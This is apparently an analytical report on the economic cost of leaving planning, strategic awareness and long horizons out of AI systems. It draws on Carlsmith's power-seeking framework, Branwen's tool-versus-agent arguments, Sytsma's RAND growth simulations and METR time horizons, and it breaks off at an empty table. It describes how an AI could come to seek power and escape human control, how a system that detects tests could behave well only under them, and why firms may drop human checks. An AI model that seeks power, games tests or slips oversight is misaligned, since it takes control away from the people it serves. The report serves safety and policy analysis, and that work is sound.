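# What it costs to leave planning and strategic awareness out of AI systems

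## Planning and strategic awareness: what they are and why they are thought useful

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the people who build, buy and regulate them need a way to show that the systems are safe. One approach is to show that a system has acceptable aims. Another is to show that it lacks the abilities it would need to do serious harm, whatever its aims. The abilities discussed most often are planning far ahead, understanding how power works in the world, and knowing one's own situation. A system without them could still give bad advice or delete the wrong files, but it could hardly plan and carry out an escape from human control.

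The main objection to leaving planning and strategic awareness out of AI systems is economic. These abilities may be a large part of what makes advanced AI worth paying for. If so, a company or country that gives them up will lose ground to one that does not. The usefulness cost of an exclusion is the value that users, developers or an economy lose because the ability is missing. Estimating that cost requires first defining the abilities, and the words for them overlap a good deal in ordinary use.

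### The abilities

Carlsmith (2021), in the Open Philanthropy report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk*, defines agentic planning as making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. One of his examples is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. She predicts the results of her actions, such as that an early alarm will get her to the gate on time, and uses those predictions to choose what to do. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to pick moves, also meets the definition. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature but doesn't meet the definition, because it has no model for predicting what its actions will do.

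The definition depends on whether people can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a planner, and it sets few requirements for the system's internal workings. The system need not contain an explicit formula for its objective, and its objectives need not be simple, constant or long-term. A system that only answers questions can qualify, even without a robot body or an internet connection.

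A language model may write a decent business plan on request. But as Carlsmith points out in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, it does not choose its words by predicting their effects and preferring that outcome to others. The model has some skill at planning, but planning does not drive its behaviour. A developer who promises to leave planning out therefore has to say whether the system will lack the skill or will have it without being driven by it.

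A planning system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is good enough to show what gaining or keeping power would bring about, and if it uses that model when it plans. Carlsmith offers two test questions, which ask what extra computing power would do for the system and what would happen if it resisted being switched off. A strategically aware system could answer about as well as a person and would use the answers in its plans. An office manager who knows that control of the budget decides which projects survive, and who plans accordingly, has strategic awareness of one small organisation. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, plans very well but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the game. Carlsmith thought the self-driving cars of 2021 also planned without it.

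Situational awareness is narrower than strategic awareness. It is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. A shop assistant shows the human equivalent when he realises that a customer is an inspector. A model can have one kind of awareness without the other. For example, a model trained on history may know how governments fall but not whether its current conversation is a test.

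A system's planning horizon is how far into the future it considers consequences when choosing an action. For a person, it might be minutes when looking for a parking space and decades when choosing a pension. It differs from the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, publishes for each model. METR's figure is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A ban on long planning horizons would therefore cover different systems from a ban on long tasks. A pension calculator projects forty years ahead while doing a sum that would take an accountant an hour, whereas a model might translate a book that would take a human translator months without considering anything beyond the next page.

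### Leaving out the ability or leaving out the motive

Suppose a jeweller wants to be sure that her cleaner will not rob the safe. She can satisfy herself that he has no idea how to open one, or she can satisfy herself that he is honest. The first corresponds to a capability exclusion, a safety standard that a developer meets by showing that a system lacks some ability, whatever its motives. The second corresponds to a motive exclusion: the developer shows that the system lacks some class of goals, whatever its abilities. (She can also move the safe to a bank. AI developers do something similar when they limit a system's affordances, the tools, permissions and access that determine which actions are open to it.)

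Excluding a motive seems better than excluding a capability, but it is hard to confirm that the motive is absent. An honest cleaner who knows about locks is more useful than an honest one who does not, but the employer has to establish that the cleaner is honest. This is difficult with AI systems because much of machine learning searches for a system that scores well on some test, without direct control over the system's objectives. Carlsmith gives the example of a program trained to find the exits of mazes. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the program may learn to look for green arrows, and nobody will notice until it is tried on a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

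Abilities look easier to check, at least while a system is weak. But Carlsmith points out that developers have strong incentives to make their leading systems more capable, so a safety method that depends on leaving out capabilities risks becoming outdated as those systems improve. How soon that might happen depends largely on how much less useful a system is without those capabilities.

### Why these abilities in particular

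Planning and strategic awareness are the usual candidates for exclusion because they could lead an AI system to seek power. Money, computing resources, influence and continued existence help with a very wide range of objectives. A system that pursues an objective its designers did not intend, can plan, and understands how power would help it will therefore tend to have a reason to seek power. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gives a small example in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek. The players learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps, although the reward depended only on who was seen. He adds that it is unclear how much planning to ascribe to those players.

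Carlsmith's 2025 essay lists conditions that must all hold for an AI system to seek power deliberately. The system must be able to plan, its planning must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to the plan it has chosen. Its search must include plans for taking power, which requires strategic or situational awareness. It must also care about results in the world over a period long enough to get power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, does not have time to steal computing power, even if a great deal more of it might help. Finally, the system must judge seeking power to be better than behaving well, after weighing its chances of success, its scruples and the consequences of getting caught.

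Capability exclusions are attractive because power-seeking requires all of these conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. A system without strategic awareness cannot identify power as useful, a system with a very short horizon has no use for it, and a system that cannot plan would have no way of getting it. Situational awareness also matters because a system that can detect when it is being tested could behave well only during tests.

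Leaving planning and strategic awareness out of an AI system does nothing about many other harms. Carlsmith imagines an AI controller of an electrical grid that, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to one town and leaves another dark in certain storms. It does real damage without seeking power. He also allows that systems outside his definitions might seek power anyway. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*, put instrumental convergence into decision-theoretic terms and concluded that it contains at least an element of truth but may have limited predictive use. If so, the benefit of leaving these capabilities out is uncertain, as is what is lost by doing so, and a developer who gives up a lot to exclude them may be guarding against behaviour that would not have occurred.

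### Carlsmith's argument that developers will want them

In Section 3 of the 2021 report, Carlsmith asks whether people will have strong incentives to build strategically aware planners with advanced capabilities once it is feasible. "Advanced capabilities" here means beating the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. He uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If customers want tables, and the cheapest way to make tables is out of flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. The broad sense matters because only one of his three reasons for expecting such incentives is that people specifically want planning and strategic awareness.

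Planning with a model of the world is useful because it is a general way of getting results in surroundings that are complex and new and leave little room for trial and error. Designing and running an experiment takes this kind of planning, and so does creating and selling a product. So do many of the smaller jobs inside such projects, like gathering information efficiently or dividing up a budget. Strategic awareness is close to the basic ability to understand what is going on and deal with other people, and anyone who wants AI help with business, political or military strategy will want it to recognise the available levers of power. Carlsmith argues that these abilities are useful even in systems that never act directly. A system that only makes forecasts may make better ones if it can plan which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

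His next reason is about training methods. Most useful tasks have too little data to train a separate system for each. It may be cheaper to train one general learner with a broad picture of how the world works and then adapt it to particular tasks. That learner may become a strategically aware planner whether or not the task requires one. For example, developers give language models their knowledge by training them on enormous amounts of internet text, which makes it hard to keep them ignorant of their strategic situation.

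The remaining reason is that these abilities may arise without developers intending them. If developers optimise a system very hard for a task that does not look like planning, such as predicting text, it could develop internal planning because planning helps with the task, and they might not be able to tell. A system can also infer strategically important facts from data that looked harmless. Several simple systems connected together may behave like an agent even though no one designed them to.

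The cost of leaving out planning and strategic awareness depends on which of these reasons applies. If the abilities are useful in themselves, the system performs worse without them and the developer loses sales. If they come with the cheapest training method, the developer pays for a more expensive method or for filtered data, and the customer may lose nothing. If they emerge without being intended, the developer has to pay for checks, because it may wrongly believe it has sold a system without planning. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that strategically aware planners are not uniquely useful for the tasks people want done.

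He gives an 80% probability that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, conditional on their being feasible by 2070. He gives 65% to that condition, so his probability for both together is 52%. He notes that someone might build such a system without strong incentives, for instance out of scientific curiosity, so the 80% is not his probability that anyone will build one. The remaining 20% mainly reflects the possibility that the combination of planning and strategic awareness is not that useful or necessary for many tasks, including tasks that seem to call for it.

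The usefulness argument is weaker for long planning horizons than for planning in general. In 2021 Carlsmith expected demand for agents with long-term objectives, because people have such objectives themselves and will want help running factories and companies. In the 2025 essay he sees no strong argument that systems that optimise over unbounded periods would be commercially useful, and thinks many of the tasks people want done finish fairly soon. Others take longer, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. Limiting the planning horizon may therefore make systems only slightly less useful for most work, but much less useful for some of the most valuable work.

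### Reasons for caution about "task X needs ability Y"

Carlsmith is wary of his own argument, which infers how an AI must run a company from how people do it. People plan, using big-picture models of what is going on, and they are the only example we have of anything that runs a company. His impression is that the track record of such inferences is "quite poor". Writing complex code might have seemed to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether language models did any. Playing StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, might have seemed to require it too, but it was unclear whether AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that played it very well, explicitly represented the long-term consequences of its moves. Driving seemed to need a broad understanding of the world, but the driverless cars of the time had little.

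He gives further reasons to expect an automated economy to rely on other kinds of system. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning. Specialised systems are often better at their one job, as a good torch is better than the light on a phone. The danger may also put some buyers off.

His most interesting case is a company that wants to automate the long-term planning done by its chief executive. One system might predict a plan's effect on earnings, and another might generate plans that the first predicts will do well. A third might predict whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth might split the chosen plan into tasks and assign them. Together these systems do the chief executive's work, though none of them is trying to maximise the company's earnings.

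People cite modularity both for and against exclusion, and the example shows why. It supports exclusion because useful strategic planning may be available from parts that are each fairly easy to understand, and a person can take over one of the parts, most naturally the one that judges whether a plan is acceptable. But the assembled system plans and has strategic awareness, and Carlsmith counts it as an agent like any other. An exclusion rule that inspects models one at a time would pass all four and so allow the combined system. He also expects efficiency to push towards removing the person, because a human slows the system down more as the machines get faster.

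The poor track record gives reason to doubt that a task needs planning or strategic awareness, but a system could still acquire these abilities, since a training method can produce them even when the task does not need them. By 2025 Carlsmith thought that existing AI agents already met several of his conditions, at least in weak forms: they could plan, their plans drove what they did, they followed through, and they aimed at results in the world. He found it harder to judge whether their plans ever included taking power and whether their horizons were long enough. He also thought that people could probably get a large amount of useful mental work from systems that lack one or more of the dangerous properties. So on his view, systems will have these abilities by default, and leaving them out is a real option, though nobody has yet measured how much usefulness would be lost.

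### Tools, agents and the person in the middle

The economic objection has an older and blunter form. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky introduced the idea of tool AI, AI that supplies information or proposals and leaves action to people, with Google Maps as the model: it ranks routes and the driver decides. Gwern Branwen replied in an essay first published in 2016 and revised since, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which gives two reasons why tools will lose out to agents. (Eric Drexler later argued the opposite, that narrow AI services would win on economic grounds.)

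Branwen's first argument is that agents are better at acting, because they do not have to wait for anybody. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. Say a job takes one unit of time, of which a human approver takes the share h and the machine takes the rest. If the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole job takes h + (1 − h)/s, and the gain in speed is

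1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

However large s becomes, the gain never exceeds 1/h. Branwen's example is a share-trading algorithm in which human oversight accounts for half the delay, so it can run at most twice as fast. If oversight accounted for a tenth of the delay, the algorithm could run at most ten times as fast.

| Human share of the time | Gain if the rest is 10 times faster | Gain if the rest is 100 times faster | Ceiling (1/h) |
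|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The same arithmetic explains why the pressure to remove the person grows over time. In the 10% case, while the machine is slow, removing the approver makes the job only 1.1 times faster, which hardly seems worth the risk. Once the machine's part runs a hundred times faster, removing the same approver makes the job about 12 times faster, even though the person works as quickly as before.

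Still, h is partly a matter of choice. If the overseer in the trading example checks only one decision in ten, the average human time per decision falls from 50% of the original total to 5%, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 20, but nine in ten decisions go unchecked. Many processes are also slowed by something other than the person or the machine. Branwen mentions an AI that proposes drug candidates for doctors to test in patients. If, say, the trial takes 98% of the time and the decision to proceed takes 1%, automating the decision saves 1%. Keeping a person in the loop slows trading and cyber defence severely but may hardly slow medicine.

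Branwen adds that human overseers can make results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the human at first chose most of the moves, later chose among the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 was mostly a source of mistakes, some of them slips of the mouse. This is good evidence about how well people pick the best move, but weaker evidence about how well they veto a disastrous one. The worst outcome in chess is losing the game, so an overseer who slightly worsens play can't make up for it by preventing something more serious. Where an action could ruin a firm or injure people, an overseer who lowers average performance might still be worth keeping, provided they catch the bad cases. Branwen doubts that they would, because people who rely on a tool lose their own skill and start to approve whatever it proposes.

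### Does agency make a system cleverer?

The second argument, which is less familiar and more ambitious, is Branwen's claim that agency improves inference and learning, so a tool will be worse than an agent even at giving advice. As evidence, he lists many cases where a system does better by making choices. For example, attention mechanisms let a neural network concentrate on the parts of an input that matter, and adaptive computation lets it spend longer on hard problems. Automated search can pick a network's architecture and settings better than a person can.

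The clearest case is active learning, in which a system chooses the examples it learns from. On a toy problem, this reduces the number of examples needed to bring the error down to ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). If the problem is to find the point on a line where the answer changes from no to yes, a learner given examples at random places needs something like a hundred to get within 1%, while one that always asks about the middle of the remaining interval halves it each time and needs about seven. AlphaGo shows the same advantage on a large scale. It was first trained to predict human moves, and playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength.

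Branwen concedes that such systems are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train, and do not always learn from fewer examples. A larger problem is that Branwen's term for these systems covers more than planning. An attention mechanism selects, in a sense, but it does not form a plan and carry it out. Some of the other examples come closer, since Carlsmith's definition allows plans about a system's own thinking, and AlphaGo fully meets that definition. None of the examples requires strategic awareness. A system can learn to ask for the most informative photograph of a cat without any notion of what would happen if it resisted shutdown. Branwen's second argument is therefore a fairly strong case against forbidding systems to make choices, but a weak case against leaving out strategic awareness.

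He also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act and just give answers, so it can do whatever a tool can, and sometimes acting helps. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting does not help, and a long enough horizon to benefit from its early experiments.

The proof is sound on its own terms, because adding options to a list never lowers the value of the best one. But it compares the best attainable performance of each kind of system, and a buyer gets whatever system training happened to produce. It also leaves out risk. To take invented numbers, suppose an agent is worth 120 to its buyer and a tool 100, and an accident would cost 3,000. The chance of an accident is 1% with the agent and 0.1% with the tool, since people sometimes approve bad advice. Net of expected losses, the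 agent is worth 90 and the tool 97. An agent with exactly the buyer's aims and excellent judgement would act as a tool whenever acting was dangerous. But the worry about power-seeking concerns agents whose aims differ from the buyer's, and with those agents the extra options are the source of the danger.

Buyers may still choose the agent. If four fifths of the damage in the example falls on other people, the agent is worth 114 to the buyer and the tool 99.4, so the buyer takes the agent, although society as a whole would be better off with the tool. Branwen grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. In this example, the pressure comes from the losses that the buyer does not bear. A liability rule that made the buyer bear them would reverse the choice, even though the agent would still be the more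 capable product.

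## A growth model of an economy with AI tools only

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report by Sytsma (2025) for RAND, an American research organisation, compares two imagined futures for a whole economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems do any job at least as well as a person, and their numbers can grow as fast as the supply of computers to run them. On average, Agent World's economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster.

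Tool World excludes much more than planning and strategic awareness, because Sytsma draws the line at whether AI can replace a worker. A system that translated books unsupervised would count as an agent, even if it planned no further than the next page and had no strategic awareness. His figure therefore estimates the cost of giving up all AI workers. A narrower exclusion that left such systems in use should cost less. Sytsma calls the two worlds extremes and expects the real economy to end up between them.

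### How the two economies work

Output in Tool World follows a standard formula from growth economics:

Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

Y is output, or GDP. K is the stock of physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of human workers. A is the level of technology, which multiplies what each worker can do. The exponent α determines how strongly output responds to capital and labour. Sytsma sets it at 0.35, so 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35%, and 1% more labour raises it by about 0.65%.

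Agent World adds a second kind of labour:

Y = K^α · (A·(L + ω·L_AI))^(1−α)

Here L_AI is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers each agent is equivalent to, between 1 and 10. An agent running around the clock works about four times as many hours as a person, and Sytsma allows for it being about twice as productive as well. If there are as many agents as workers and ω is 1, labour doubles, so output rises at once by a factor of 2^0.65, or 1.57. Output eventually reaches twice its original level, as the economy builds the extra machines and offices to match.

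The number of agents depends on computing hardware. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on hardware each year, and the price falls by 15% a year until it reaches a hundredth of its 2025 level. After a take-off year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents that each unit of hardware runs rises as hardware gets cheaper. Sytsma uses this rise to represent AI systems that make more of themselves. The human population grows by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by 2045.

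Technology improves through research:

Ȧ = λ · R^β · A^φ

Ȧ is the yearly improvement in technology and R is research effort. Sytsma chooses the constant λ so that productivity grows by about 0.9% in 2025. He sets β to 1, so twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. It starts at 0.45, and he lets it shift slightly as agents take over research. He explains that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and that φ = 0 would mean no such effect. In the printed formula, however, the effect disappears at φ = 1, so the exponent should perhaps be 1 − φ. The difference is small at φ = 0.45, where a doubling of technology lowers the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain by 32% with the printed exponent and by 27% with 1 − φ.

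In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers, and AI tools make each of them 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, R also includes the agents that do research, with each agent counting as 1 to 20 people.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Both worlds start from the same position in 2025.

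| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's output in 2045 is on average 3.55 times Tool World's, but a small number of runs with explosive growth raise that average well above the typical result. A calculation from the table, which Sytsma does not make himself, shows this. In the typical run, growth of 4.6% a year instead of 2.0% gives a ratio after twenty years of (1.046/1.020)^20, or about 1.65. The mean growth rates give only 2.1. If 99 runs in 100 ended at 1.65, a single run that ended at about 190 would raise the average to 3.55. Some of Sytsma's runs end with Agent World several orders of magnitude richer, and he advises caution about them. A country that gave up agents would, in the typical run, forgo an economy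 about two thirds larger, along with a small chance of a far larger one.

Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs, though only by around 0.1 percentage points a year. The printed equations suggest this happens because tools boost human researchers in Tool World but not in Agent World, so Agent World can do slightly less research when agents are scarce. A real economy with agents would presumably keep its tools, so these runs are weak evidence for leaving out planning and strategic awareness.

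Sytsma also found that the gap depends most on how many agents a unit of hardware can run, an assumption he varies by a factor of a thousand and calls highly speculative. If the draws are spread evenly over that range, nine in ten lie within a factor of ten of the maximum. If they are spread evenly over powers of ten, only a third do, so the median depends partly on how the values are sampled. The range may also understate how many agents a unit can run. Sytsma's appendix estimates that a brain-like agent needs 2 × 10^19 operations per working day, about a quarter of one of his units, while his runs assume that an agent needs between 100 and 100,000 units. If the brain estimate is anywhere near right, agents could need far less hardware than in any of the 1,000 runs, and the gap would be wider.

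He then sorts the runs by how much of the research workforce consists of agents. Agent World gains only marginally on Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of that workforce, but by 2045 it is growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster in runs where they make up 90% or more. In those runs, productivity growth first slows because new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, then recovers after 2042 once there are enough agents to offset this. Sytsma takes this as a sign that cautious, partial adoption might capture only a fraction of the benefits.

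That inference is shaky, because nobody in the model chooses the share of agents. Runs with few agents are mostly runs in which agents are expensive to operate or the economy buys little hardware, so an economy like that would lose little by banning agents. Those runs don't show that a country with cheap, capable agents would lose nearly all the benefit by keeping them out of half its laboratories.

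### How much risk would cancel the gain

Sytsma assumes that agents in Agent World are safe, so his model contains no accidents. He asks how large the benefits he leaves out, such as safety or stability, would need to be to make Tool World the better choice. He adds up each world's output to 2045, discounting it by 8% a year, and compares the totals as a planner who dislikes risk would. The planner values an amount of output c at c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or at the logarithm of c if γ is 1. A higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk.

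With γ at 0.5, Tool World needs extra benefits worth 23% of its discounted output, or 2.8 times 2025 GDP. With γ at 10, it needs extra benefits worth 10%, or 1.2 times 2025 GDP. Sytsma considers these thresholds fairly modest, given the value of preventing human extinction.

They look small beside 3.55 because the gains come late. In most runs the two economies take ten to fifteen years to diverge, and at a discount rate of 8% a dollar of output in 2045 counts for 21 cents. Risk aversion also reduces the weight of the few runs with explosive growth.

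Sytsma's thresholds can be converted into a probability of disaster, though he does not do this himself. Suppose that Agent World has a probability p of losing all output at the start, and that Tool World has no such risk. With γ at 0.5, the planner values output by its square root, so a total loss is worth zero and Agent World keeps 1 − p of its expected value. If Agent World's output is worth 1.23 times Tool World's, the two worlds tie when (1 − p) · √1.23 = 1, which makes p about 10%. Sytsma's printed formula instead divides Tool World's value by Agent World's. If the 23% is Tool World's shortfall from Agent World, they tie when 1 − p = √0.77, which makes p about 12%. The first reading fits his other figures better, since Tool World's discounted output is about 12 times the GDP of 2025, and 23% of 12 is 2.8.

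With γ at 1 or more, the planner's valuation falls without limit as output approaches zero, so no finite gain can make up for any chance of total loss. This is partly a quirk of the formula, since people do accept small risks of death, so a lesser catastrophe is also worth considering, one that leaves the planner with a tenth of Tool World's discounted output. The first two columns of figures below are Sytsma's. The last two are calculated here from his figures, and the final column uses the first reading of his formula.

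| Risk aversion (γ) | Benefit Tool World needs | In multiples of 2025 GDP | Chance of total loss that cancels Agent World's advantage | Chance of being left with a tenth that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 2.8 | 10–12% | 14% |
| 1 | 21% | 2.5 | any | 7.6% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.2 | any | 1.7% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.7 | any | 0.004% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.2 | any | under one in a billion |

So the case for agents depends heavily on the planner's attitude to risk. A planner fairly relaxed about risk would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, while a moderately cautious one would refuse a one-in-fifty chance of losing most of it. A catastrophe late in the period would be easier to accept because people would already have had the earlier years' output. The benefits from agents might also continue after 2045. Sytsma estimates in a footnote that if the growth gap persisted, Tool World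 would need benefits worth 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP. At the top of that range, the relaxed planner would accept up to a roughly 16% chance of losing everything.

### The value of an earlier take-off

Sytsma also estimates what Agent World would gain if take-off came a year sooner. At a discount rate of 8%, the median estimate is 60% of a year's GDP, and the fifth and ninety-fifth percentiles are 20% and 380%. He calculates that the median is equivalent to about 5% of GDP for each month, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. A safety measure that delayed take-off by about two years would therefore, he says, use up the whole gap between the two worlds for a very cautious planner, which is 1.2 times GDP.

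The 60% overstates what take-off itself is worth, because Sytsma's method moves every later year of output forward by one and so also counts growth that would have happened anyway. By the same method, an economy growing at a steady 2% with no take-off would score about 20% of GDP. Subtracting that makes a year worth closer to 40% and raises the tolerable delay from two years to three. The calculation also assumes that haste does not make the agents less safe, so it cannot settle whether a delay for safety work is worthwhile.

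### Do tools add so little?

In the model, AI tools make Tool World only 3% richer by 2045 than a world with no AI. This is largely because tools directly raise only researchers' productivity. If a call-centre worker handles a fifth more calls with an AI assistant, the extra calls add nothing to output. Sytsma's appendix cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% across a range of occupations, but he uses them only to set the boost to research. If tools instead made half of all workers 20% more productive, effective labour would rise by a tenth and output would immediately rise by about 6%, twice the gain he attributes to tools over twenty years.

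Other economists' estimates vary widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would make Sytsma's estimate for tools generous. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.5 to 1.3 points. An extra 1.3 points a year for a decade would raise output by 14%. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists higher estimates, including 1.5 points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Martin Baily and two co-authors. These forecasts do not separate tools from agents as Sytsma does, though several concern systems much like those already in use.

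If tools are worth more than 3%, a country that stops at tools will be better off than Sytsma's figures imply. But the ratio between the two worlds may not change much, because people in Agent World can use the same tools. The gap would narrow most where agents had already taken over the work, because few people would be left for the tools to help.

### Tasks that still need people

In Agent World, agents and people are perfect substitutes, so with enough agents, no job has to wait for a person and output can grow without limit. Sytsma acknowledges that this may overstate growth and that studies of current AI mostly find it complements human labour. A hospital with free, instant diagnoses would still need staff to turn patients over in bed, and it could treat only as many patients as they could look after.

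Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this kind of bottleneck into their model. Machines can replace people within a task, but a surplus of one task is a poor substitute for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one task can make up for another, and they set it at 0.3. If AI did a share s of the economy's work infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

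(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at about a third of GDP. Doing all of it infinitely well would then raise output by only about 18%. The gain rises steeply with σ. At σ = 0.5 it is 50%, at 0.75 output more than triples, and at 1 the gain becomes infinite. Sytsma assumes that no work is reserved for people, which puts him beyond the top of that range.

Bottlenecks matter less if AI keeps taking over new tasks and speeds up research as it does so, a case Jones and Tonetti also simulate. If machines improve as fast as they have in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, hardly more than in Tool World. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, well above Agent World's average. But this faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, when actual growth is about 2%.

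The two models also differ in how they treat research. Both take their estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find from the same 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, but Sytsma uses an exponent of 0.45 and Jones and Tonetti use −2. The exponents are not directly comparable because the models measure knowledge differently, but the negative one slows discovery much more. Much of Agent World's explosive growth depends on agents overcoming that slowdown.

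In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones's work, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects a faster acceleration, with growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts range from 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year. It suggests watching whether research output begins to depend more on computing power than on the number of researchers. As of May 2026, American patents per researcher had not obviously changed, though any change would take time to appear in patent data.

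Economists as a group lean towards the lower figures. Karger and colleagues asked them to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to Agent World. The economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 under that scenario. They gave the scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The sample included 69 economists (Wladawsky-Berger 2026). Their long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of when they expected it to arrive. How much a tools-only economy would lose may therefore remain unsettled even as models become more capable.

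Jones and Tonetti also provide evidence that a lasting exclusion could be expensive, even with bottlenecks. They consider a case in which American businesses automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving. Productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower, because the better machines would have been limited to a fixed set of tasks. At one percentage point a year for 73 years, that loss would have left productivity at about half its actual level.

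The freeze is an imperfect comparison for Tool World because it would have kept out welding robots and payroll software as well as anything resembling an agent. The estimate also depends on a list of automated tasks that Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT, a step they call heroic, and on the value of σ; with σ at 0.1, the loss is 57%. But if agents turn out to be the main way new tasks are automated, a permanent ban on them would begin to resemble the freeze.

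### Unsafe agents, slow adoption and other countries

Sytsma's assumption that agents are safe matters more if bottlenecks are real. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. Large gains require AI to take over nearly all tasks, but an attacker needs to break only one important link. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Since Sytsma discounts the future at 8% a year, early harm and late benefits would both weaken the case for agents.

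Agents may also need checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a February 2026 paper, treats human time for verification as the limit on growth once agents can do the work cheaply. If every ten hours of agent work needed one hour of human checking, each person could cover at most ten agents. Output could still rise a great deal, but the number of useful agents would again be tied to the size of the population, the constraint Agent World is supposed to remove. Firms could avoid this limit by skipping the checks, which the paper argues becomes rational for individual firms as agents outpace oversight. Using AI to check AI may give false confidence, because both can share blind spots.

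In the model, Agent World also adopts its new workforce without unemployment, political resistance or electricity shortages. Sytsma (2025) is less optimistic about speed in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer published two months later, and says that AI may take time to work through the economy, as electricity and the internet did. Because the model covers only twenty years and heavily discounts late gains, a delay of even five or ten years would reduce the gains Tool World forgoes through 2045.

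Finally, the model contains one economy, with no trade or rivals. Sytsma notes that a country with agents could outgrow one without them, but he cannot say whether the country without them would catch up by importing the results. It might partly catch up, because ideas are easy to copy. For example, a country that banned agents could still prescribe drugs that foreign agents had discovered. It could also buy the work of foreign agents directly, though that would undermine the ban.

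Without such imports, and at the median growth rates, people in the tools-only country would be about 30% richer in 2045 than in 2025, which most of them might find acceptable. But the country would be under pressure because its economy would be only 60% as large as the economy of a rival that started at the same size and adopted agents.

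## Software agents in 2025 and 2026: what customers pay for

Sytsma's growth model had to use an assumed value for AI workers. Software companies already buy something close to such workers in the form of coding agents, which are AI models with tools for reading files, writing and running code, and correcting errors. A limit on how long or how independently agents work would be expensive if customers mainly pay for hours of unsupervised work, and much less so if they mainly pay for quick help that a person checks.

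Studies of what programmers produce with agents, and records of how much freedom customers allow those agents, come closer to showing what customers pay for than total revenue does. Total revenue at OpenAI or at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines chat subscriptions, short coding requests and long unattended runs, so it can't show how much customers spend on each.

### Time horizons and a one-hour ceiling

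METR tests agents on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it paid skilled professionals to do the same work and recorded how long they took. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

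All but the last row of the table below come from estimates that METR (2026) published in January. The last row is from May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also warned then that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure in the last row is only a lower bound. The final column is this report's own calculation.

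| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval | Doublings above one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
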